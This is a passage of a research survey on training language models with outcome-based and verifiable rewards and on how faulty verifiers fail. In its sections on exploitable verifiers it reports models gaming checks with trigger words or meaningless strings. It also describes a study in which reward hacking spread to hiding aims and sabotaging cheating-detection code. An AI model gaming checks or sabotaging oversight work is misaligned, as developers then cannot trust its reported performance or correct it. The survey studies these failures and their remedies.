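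## Measured outcomes as the check

A developer can measure how useful a piece of training data is by training a model on it and then testing the model. Compilers and proof checkers can check an answer as soon as it is finished, but a check based on outcomes has to wait for a result. The model predicts something, acts, or studies new material, and the outcome serves as the label for the data. These labels can cover tasks without an answer key, but they may be slow or expensive to collect, and luck affects many of them.

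### Test scores after training

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write study notes and rewarded it according to how much it learned from them. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and lists its implications. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after four years of work, one note might say that work began in 1928. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the notes, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL uses the copy's score as the score for the notes.

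People wrote the questions and reference answers, which come from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset with about five questions per passage in this experiment. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer matched the reference and was instructed to ignore its own knowledge. The check is therefore grounded, apart from possible grading errors. But it tests the notes only indirectly, so a false note can survive if none of the questions depends on it.

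In each of two rounds, the researchers took 50 passages and had the model write five sets of notes for each. They kept the set that led to the best score on each passage and fine-tuned the model to write notes like those. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly on new passages:

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
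| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's notes, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's notes, after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Unselected notes already helped, and selecting them by test score added another 7.3 points in the single-passage setting. A different prompt helped even more. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it reached 49.4% without SEAL training, and SEAL then raised that to 55.6%. Across five prompts, two rounds of SEAL added between 2.5 and 11.4 points, so the reward seems to contribute something that a good prompt doesn't. But the researchers didn't include a run trained on randomly chosen notes, so some of the gain could come from extra practice at writing them.

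This reward takes a lot of computation because every set of notes requires its own training run. Zweiger and colleagues tested each set three times to reduce noise, so each round required 750 training runs and took about six hours on two high-end processors. The reward also covers only the current passage. When the model learned one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell.

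SEAL can't train on passages that have no questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself while it can still see the passage. That would make the method more like SPICE, but if the model misread the passage, it could write both a false note and a test that rewards that note.

### Forecasts and events

In forecasting, the outcome of the event determines the correct answer. People still have to write the question and a rule for deciding what happened, but nobody needs to know the answer in advance.

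The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.64 and 0.36. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25.

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger used these outcomes to rank a model's own reasoning in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025). They took questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and gave two 14-billion-parameter models a summary of the news from before each event. Each model wrote two pieces of reasoning per question, each ending in a different probability. The reasoning whose forecast was closer to the outcome became the preferred answer in a pair, and the model trained on 9,427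 such pairs with DPO. In the example above, the reasoning behind the 0.8 would be preferred if the event happened, and the reasoning behind the 0.6 otherwise.

A control model trained in the same way, but with the better answer in each pair chosen at random. The table shows average Brier scores on 2,300 later questions:

| Model | Before training | Random labels | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
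| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The control differed only in its labels, which makes this one of the cleaner tests of a grounded check. The real outcomes account for about two thirds of Phi-4's improvement and all of DeepSeek-R1's. Both models ended up close to the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. Two of the three researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that develops forecasting methods, so independent replication would be useful.

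Waiting for events would make training very slow, so developers mostly use past events whose outcomes the model hasn't learned. This works only if nothing reveals the outcome. A misdated article can reveal it, and so can the model's pretraining data. In the follow-up paper *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used another model to search the news summaries for information from after the forecast date, and removed the affected questions from the test. They also showed the forecasting model each training question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes themselves.

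*Future-as-Label* (2026) treats this approach as an extension of RLVR in which the reward arrives late. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies the approach to live questions. Its model trained for eight consecutive days, and its accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved from day to day.

One event can also provide more than one training example. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model forecast each event on several dates, searching only the news available by each date, and scored every forecast against the eventual outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Because the model had to find its own evidence, the scoring also rewarded better searching. On 230 later events, many with more than two possible outcomes, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These Brier scores add up the errors over all possible outcomes,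 so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

### When luck rewards a bad forecast

A single outcome can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 0.95 probability of landing heads. If the coin lands heads, the forecast's squared error is 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. If it lands tails, the squared error is 0.9025. After one flip, the 0.95 forecast is ahead of the 0.5 forecast half the time, but after 20 flips it is ahead only about 2% of the time. Smaller errors take many more flips to detect. A constant forecast of 0.6 still has about a 2% chance of being ahead after 400 flips.

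Luck can also reinforce bad reasoning. If an event with a 10% chance happens, the reasoning behind a 30% forecast will score better than the reasoning behind the correct 10% forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened.

Training on many events averages out this luck, but only if the training method preserves the size of the errors. Suppose ten events each have a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. The model gives two forecasts for each, 0.85 and 0.95, which are equally far from the truth:

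| What happens | Score of 0.85 | Score of 0.95 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens (nine times) | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.02 for 0.95 |
| The event doesn't happen (once) | 0.7225 | 0.9025 | 0.18 for 0.85 |

The overconfident forecast scores better by 0.02 nine times out of ten and worse by 0.18 once, so the two forecasts have the same average Brier score. But GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. When the group is these two forecasts, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1, however large the difference. The overconfident forecast therefore gets +1 nine times out of ten, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

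Turtel and colleagues saw this when they used the negative Brier score as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%, but some of the model's reasoning contained gibberish or switched between languages. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also traces overconfidence to this division, and reports that two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated forecasts.

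In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss the problem.

Preference pairs have the same weakness, because they record which forecast was closer but not by how much. This may explain a side effect in the first study by Turtel and colleagues. After training, DeepSeek-R1's share of excellent forecasts (scores below 0.05) rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, but its share of very bad forecasts (scores above 0.5) also rose, from 7.5% to 8.5%.

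The best model in the follow-up scored 0.190 on 1,265 new questions (lower is better), compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. That model had also trained on 100,000 additional machine-written questions and combined seven forecasts per question, so better rewards don't explain the whole gain. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, much better than any model in the study.

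### Learning from the results of actions

An agent is a model that acts, for example by clicking links or calling other programs. Developers often train agents to imitate expert demonstrations, but these don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, had agents try their own actions at each step of expert demonstrations and recorded the results. In one method, the agent learned to predict the result of an action, such as the error message after an invalid date, before training on the demonstrations. In the other method, the agent compared the results and explained why the expert's action was better. When shopping for a shirt with a $20 budget, it might explain that the $30 shirt it had clicked was the right colour but too expensive. The agent then trained on these explanations together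 with the demonstrations.

This method has no reward, and nothing accepts or rejects the agent's actions. But the recorded results are grounded, because if the shop changed its prices, the pages the agent sees would change even if the agent stayed the same.

The researchers tested three models in eight environments, and both methods beat imitation every time, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. The table shows success rates for Llama 3.1 8B in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks:

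| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Explanations written without seeing any results | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Preference pairs of expert actions and the agent's own | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Predicting results, then demonstrations | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Demonstrations and explanations based on results | 58.2% | 85.2% |

Explanations written without seeing any results supported the correct action, but they could contain invented facts about pages the agent had never visited, and training on them did more harm than good. Access to results probably explains much of the 33-point difference between the two kinds of explanation in WebShop. Some of it may have other causes, because the better explanations also compared several actions and the researchers mixed them with the original demonstrations.

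The method still depends on experts, though less than imitation does. In WebShop, it needed only an eighth of the demonstrations to beat imitation of the full set. The explanations also rely on the expert's choice being the best one. When Zhang and colleagues had the agent try many alternatives, some would also have succeeded, which made the explanations less useful.

Real websites are harder to learn from than simulated shops. On WebArena-Lite, which uses more realistic sites, both methods raised the same Llama model's success rate only from 4.9% to 8.5%.

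### Game scores

Games end with a clear result, and a computer can play thousands of them. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items. The players discuss a deal and then submit separate claims. If the claims are compatible, each player scores the value of the items they get. Otherwise, both score zero.

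Suppose Alice and Ben are dividing three books, two hats and a ball. Alice values each book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 2, while Ben values each hat at 3, the ball at 4 and the books at nothing. If Alice takes the books and Ben takes the rest, she scores 6 and he scores 10. If they agree on this split but Alice then claims the ball as well, neither scores anything.

Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games in each round. A program kept the dialogues with above-average scores, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In the semi-competitive version, where players care only about their own score, the average rose from 0.4 to 5.8. In the cooperative version, where both receive the combined score, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1. Average scores also rose when the model played with people, from 0.8 to 4.9 in the semi-competitive game and from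 4.6 to a peak of 11.6 in the cooperative one.

The model also contradicted itself less often. In semi-competitive games, 27% of its messages at first misstated the player's own values, proposed impossible deals or broke an agreement, and training cut that share to 6%. The cooperative version began at 24% and ended at 4%. GPT-4 labeled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample of 100. Although the game's score didn't measure consistency directly, a player who invents items or breaks an agreement often ends up with no deal, so the filter removed many such dialogues.

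The model didn't learn much about negotiating. Nearly all its improvement came from reaching more deals, as the share of semi-competitive games that ended in one rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. When Liao and colleagues left out the games with no deal, scores in semi-competitive games with people no longer rose over training. The filter may be partly responsible because it compares scores across games with different items and values, so a mediocre negotiator can score above average in a game where the players happen to want different things.

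In a strictly competitive version of the game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the model got better at making deals with its own copy but not with GPT-4. A game score is grounded in the rules, but it also depends on the other player. If that player is always a copy of the model, habits that work only with a copy can earn high scores.

### Physical experiments

Robots and laboratory instruments can check claims about the physical world, but every trial takes time and materials. Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup in 50% of attempts with one training method and 60% with another. Telling the two methods apart with reasonable confidence takes about 200 attempts for each, or nearly seven hours in total at one minute per attempt.

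One way to reduce the cost is to learn from experiments that laboratories have already recorded. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) does this with xenobots, small moving structures that assemble themselves from frog cells. In each recording, a xenobot received one electrical pulse, whose length varied between recordings. The aim is to learn which pulse to use for a given instruction in ordinary language.

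The study had to separate behaviour that depends on the pulse from behaviour that happens anyway. If xenobots turned left in 60% of recordings regardless of the pulse, a system instructed to "turn left" would succeed 60% of the time without controlling anything. Training on those successes would wrongly attribute chance turns to the pulse.

To test whether a language model could replace hand-made labels, the researchers also compared its scores for plots of the xenobots with independent measurements. This is a sensible way to use grounded data that is hard to collect, because a few measurements can show where an ungrounded judge is reliable.

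A measurement still needs interpretation. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, tries to make inorganic materials, uses machine learning to help interpret the data, and chooses further experiments based on the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that A-Lab's researchers published a correction in January 2026 that revised their claims about which materials were new and which syntheses had worked. An instrument reading is grounded, but the label "new material" also depends on what other researchers have already made and on how someone interprets the data. A model trained on a wrong label will learn the mistake, as it would from a wrong answer key.

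### The case for learning from experience

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that AI is entering an "era of experience", in which systems increasingly improve through their own interactions rather than from human data. Zhang and colleagues favor this shift because good demonstrations are expensive and cover only what experts happened to do, and because an agent that only imitates them can't learn from its own mistakes. They also point to AlphaGo, which became better than any human at Go by learning from the results of games.

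The experiments with forecasts and online shopping support part of this argument. In both, training with real outcomes improved the model more than the same kind of training without them. But Zhang and colleagues object that many tasks have no outcome that a program can score. After an agent submits a web form, for example, the site may confirm that it received the form but not show whether every field was correct. Other tasks take so many steps that it is hard to tell which action caused the final result.

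Yang, Fu and colleagues add that rewards from an environment may still depend on human-made rules and environments. In these experiments, people wrote SEAL's test questions, Polymarket's rules for settling bets and the negotiation game's scoring rules. Learning from experience therefore reduces the need for people to judge each answer, but people still have to decide what counts as success.

This objection limits how soon Silver and Sutton's argument can apply to everyday work, though it doesn't refute the argument. Liao and colleagues expect that self-play outside games will have to rely on trained evaluators, because no program adds up the score in a real negotiation. The agent would then learn from its own experience, but a model would classify that experience as a success or failure.

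## Wrong verdicts and checks that can be gamed

A developer can define success correctly and still build a check that gives wrong verdicts. Suppose a program marks answers to the pencil question. A random error might flip one verdict in ten, regardless of the answer. A consistent bias would mark certain answers wrongly every time, for example because the key contains a misprint or because the program accepts only the bare number and rejects "399 pencils". An exploitable error would let the model earn the reward without solving the problem, such as by including a certain phrase in its answer.

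### Why exploitable errors grow

When a check has an exploitable error, training raises its false-accept rate by making the wrong answers it accepts more common, but if its errors are random, the rate stays the same however the model changes.

Suppose 20% of the model's answers to a question are correct, and another 1% are wrong but contain the phrase. The verifier accepts both groups, so its false-accept rate is only 1 in 80. If each round multiplies the weight of every accepted answer by 7.39, as in the earlier example of vote rewards, the shares change like this:

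| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20% | 63% | 89% | 94% |
| Wrong answers with the phrase | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Other wrong answers | 79% | 34% | 6% | 1% |
| False-accept rate | 1% | 9% | 41% | 84% |

The model still improves on this question because correct answers were initially more common than the phrase. On a harder question, where only 0.1% of answers are correct, the phrase would end up in about 91% of answers. The phrase also works on every question, so training reinforces it far more often than any particular correct answer.

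### How much random error training tolerates

For random errors, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise the verifier's accuracy in one number:

J = true-accept rate − false-accept rate

J is the difference between the average rewards of correct and incorrect answers. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of correct answers is J/σ higher than that of incorrect ones. In theory, the model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative.

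Rad and colleagues tested this by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the program tests. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
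| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

At the same J of 0.3, false accepts did more harm than false rejects. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, but their formulas for late training predict the opposite, that the error rate should fall faster without false rejects. The start of training explains the result better. When the model is right 12.8% of the time, σ is about 0.19 with only false rejects and 0.44 with only false accepts. Dividing by σ therefore gives correct answers more than twice the advantage when the errors are false rejects.

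The theory also predicts that random errors only slow learning, so a noisy run with positive J should eventually catch up. The experiment ended after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so it can't confirm this. With a KL penalty, the theory instead predicts that noise lowers the model's final accuracy.

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their rate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python tasks. In one set of runs, they flipped the verdicts on all the answers to a question together. The average score late in training was 0.890 without noise. It fell by less than one point at noise rates up to 20% and by two points at 30%, although the margins of error allow larger losses. At 40%, it fell substantially. At a rate of 10%, flipping all the verdicts for a question together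 barely changed the final score, whereas flipping verdicts individually lowered it by about two points.

GRPO's formula explains why flipping a whole group's verdicts does less damage than flipping them individually. Flipping the whole group reverses every advantage, so at a noise rate of p the average signal is 1 − 2p times its original size, or 80% at a rate of 10%. If all eight answers are wrong, flipping every verdict still gives equal rewards, so the model learns nothing. But flipping only one gives that wrong answer an advantage of +2.65. When each verdict has an independent 10% chance of flipping, at least one of the eight flips 57% of the time, so training often strongly reinforces a wrong answer to a question the model can't solve.

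Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flipped rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were flipped.

### Wrong keys and rejected formats

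A wrong label rewards the same mistake every time the question appears. Rahman and colleagues created such labels by replacing correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models scored close to those trained on clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse when at least 50% were wrong. The Llama model's training reward in mathematics rose almost equally fast with right and wrong labels, which suggests that it was memorising them.

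These tolerances may be too optimistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that also made wrong labels from a model's mistakes and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. In that study, wrong labels lowered the average mathematics score by 1.5 points at a noise rate of 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%. Some Qwen models also improve with random rewards, so their gains are weak evidence of how well they learn from a partly wrong answer key.

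False rejects usually do less lasting damage, because the model can learn to avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at the arithmetic task, though later than with a correct verifier. But if a verifier rejects every answer on a subject, the model cannot avoid the rejections and learns nothing about that subject.

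### When the model finds a weakness

Egashira and colleagues also built exploitable errors into the verifier for the same task of adding and subtracting decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word.

The result depended on what else the model did when it used the word. A polite opening word left the reasoning mostly intact. Once the model had learned to use it, every answer earned the full reward, so the model learned nothing more from training. A word associated with programming led the model to write code and make up the code's output, so its accuracy collapsed. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming word, compared with 85.6% with the correct verifier.

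Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a correct verifier would give to answers containing the trigger phrase. In the pencil example, if one correct answer and two wrong ones contain the phrase, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58)/3, or about +0.19. If only wrong answers contained it, the value would be −0.58. In the experiments, common phrases with a negative value tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive value usually made accuracy level off too soon. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear during training.

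A low initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to safety. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth, and its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. The researchers then accepted near misses on only one side of the truth, which halved the range of wrong answers that could pass. The results got worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the verifier now consistently pushed the model's answers away from the truth in one direction.

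### Rules and models as verifiers

Even with a correct answer key, a verifier has to decide whether a model's answer matches it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed rules with language models as verifiers of mathematics answers. When a rule-based verifier accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But on average, the rules rejected 14% of correct answers, often because the format differed, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which could solve problems with more complicated answers.

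The researchers then added a small language model that rechecked every answer the rules had rejected. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with each verifier and measured its best average score on six mathematics tests:

| Verifier during training | Best average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules plus a general 1.5B model | 57.3 |
| Rules plus the same 1.5B model, fine-tuned for checking | 55.6 |

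Fine-tuning had made the small model a better verifier on a fixed set of answers. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training steps, the Qwen model learned to get the verifier's approval with single symbols or meaningless text. The training reward jumped, but the true share of correct answers fell, and training eventually collapsed.

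The general model was also easy to fool in direct tests, but the Qwen model didn't learn to fool it during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model wasn't strong enough. If they are right, a verifier that seems safe with one model may fail with a stronger one.

Larger judges can have the same weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that had a reference answer on responses containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening to a solution. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B approved such responses 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. When a vulnerable judge supplied the training reward, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the same stock phrase.

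Rules aren't always better, though. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to compare by rule. Huang and colleagues had more success with a model that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first. It rarely accepted trivial strings as correct, and its rewards stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the true ones throughout training.

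### Faulty tests

Program tests are grounded, but the people or models that write them make mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it audited had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed to solve, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

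Wrong solutions can also pass the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found a known-incorrect solution that passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it tried. These tests are used for evaluation, but tests used for training, such as those from existing projects in Wei and colleagues' software self-play, can have the same faults.

Loose tests don't always harm training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied naturally occurring false accepts in a set of short Python problems. They found that the loose tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The false accepts also didn't become more common over 800 steps. The gaps in the tests probably differed from problem to problem, so the model had no single trick to learn.

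Other grounded checks have a general weakness, which is that they can work correctly without testing what researchers want the model to learn. In one logic task that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model had to find a rule that sorts examples into groups. The program correctly checked whether each example ended up in the right group, but it didn't check whether the model had found a rule. Trained models learned to list each example's group instead, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

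### When cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks with known weaknesses.

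The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and hiding its aims while appearing to follow its developers' wishes. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three changes were more effective:

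- Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour.
- Safety training on a greater variety of situations reduced the misbehaviour in agent tasks.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost all the time.

The last result suggests that the model learned something broader from cheating when the instructions implied that cheating was wrong. But the model still cheats under this remedy, so it doesn't learn to solve the tasks. The researchers also chose weak tests and supplied information about cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

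Cheating can pass from one model to another through synthetic data. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's work, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the data with an accurate check before fine-tuning prevented this.

### What reduces the damage

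If errors are random and the developer knows their rates, a formula can correct the average reward:

corrected reward = (reward − false-accept rate) / J

With a true-accept rate of 0.9 and a false-accept rate of 0.1, the corrected reward is 1.125 for an accepted answer and −0.125 for a rejected one. On average, a correct answer then earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The correction divides by J, the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate, so a small J magnifies the noise.

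*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of correction and a more stable version that needs only the false-reject rate. Gupta and Joshi report that when the researchers added false rejects that depended on the answer's format, the stable version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over rule-based rewards were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The stable version didn't help in the study with wrong keys based on the model's own mistakes, and no study in the review tested either version against exploitable errors.

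Hidden tests make it harder for a solution that fits only the visible examples to pass. In the logic task, a stricter check used an equivalent version of each problem, so answering with a list of groups no longer passed. This kept the gap between the training reward and true performance near zero. But adding tests can also introduce errors. In one study, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak checks were defective and rejected the reference solution.

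Using several verifiers helps most when their errors are independent. If three verifiers each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers, and their errors are independent, requiring all three to accept an answer would reduce the rate to 0.1%. But Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Combining different kinds of check, such as a program test and a model's review, may work better than adding similar judges.

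Updating the verifier can fix weaknesses as the model finds them. In another study in the review, researchers fine-tuned a judge on strings that had fooled it. The average number of false accepts during training fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses seen across two datasets disappeared. But one update isn't enough, because a new search found strings that still fooled the updated judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

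Occasionally using a more accurate verifier also helps. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier once every ten steps, models that had stopped improving too early reached much better results. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step. In most cases, the model kept using the trigger word but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the weakness would matter again if the correct verifier were removed.

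Early stopping can prevent collapse, but it can't make up for what the model failed to learn. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the best version trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored 55.6, only 0.6 points more than with rules alone. Choosing when to stop also requires evidence other than the training reward, which rose as the model got worse. They spotted the problem by having GPT-4o grade the answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, after finding that its verdicts closely matched people's.

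## Whether verified data teaches anything new

A grounded check rejects wrong answers, but every answer it accepts still came from the model. Training on verified data may therefore be another form of sharpening, like training on votes or confidence, except that it shifts probability toward correct answers. If so, the model becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve but doesn't learn to solve new ones.

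### Counting what a model can solve

Researchers test this by comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, before and after training. They draw n answers to a question, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. In the pencil example, two of the eight answers are correct, so pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or 46%.

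A model can improve at small k and get worse at large k. Suppose it solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training takes one problem to 90% and the other to zero:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer. But a developer with a proof checker and enough computation for 100 attempts would do better with the original model. The original would also produce verified answers to both problems for the next round of training, while the trained model would produce them for only one.

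### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with RLVR beat their starting models at small k, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

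The starting models could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve. On two competition problems, the starting model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could plausibly have written them. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every k that Yue and colleagues tested.

Verified training can lose rare solutions even when the check makes no mistakes. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, so the problem usually provides no training signal. Training on other problems still changes the model's general behavior, and the rare solution can disappear without the check ever rejecting it. Reduced randomness in the output explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature until the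 trained model's output was as varied as the original's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the original when both had many attempts at each one.

### Lucky answers and longer training

A model with enough attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. Each AIME question has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct.

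The 32-billion-parameter starting model caught up with its RLVR-trained version on ordinary pass@k. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was less clear on two easier sets, and it showed no gain on Minerva, whose physics problems and free-form answers differ from the training data.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer can favour sound reasoning. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, and let α and β be the chances that sound and unsound reasoning reach the right answer. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

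sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 40% of rollouts use sound reasoning that always succeeds and the rest guess among five options, these averages are +0.96 and −0.64. Each lucky guess still earns as much as a sound solution, but there are fewer lucky guesses than failed ones. The formula explains why sound reasoning becomes more common, which is compatible with sharpening. It doesn't show that the model learns any reasoning it lacked.

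The measure also relies on an ungrounded check, an eight-billion-parameter language model that judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Yue and colleagues had also looked for lucky answers by hand. Among the AIME problems that the starting model rarely solved, they found that it had produced at least one sound solution to five of the six they could assess, compared with four of six for the trained model. These samples are tiny, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

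Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for longer and reported new reasoning patterns. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suggested that earlier runs had covered a single subject and ended before the model could explore properly, but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Longer training alone is unlikely to be enough, since pass@256 kept falling as training went on in Yue and colleagues' run. Wen and colleagues also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported gains up to k = 1,024 and a lasting lead on recent programming problems, so the programming results conflict too.

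### The dispute in 2026

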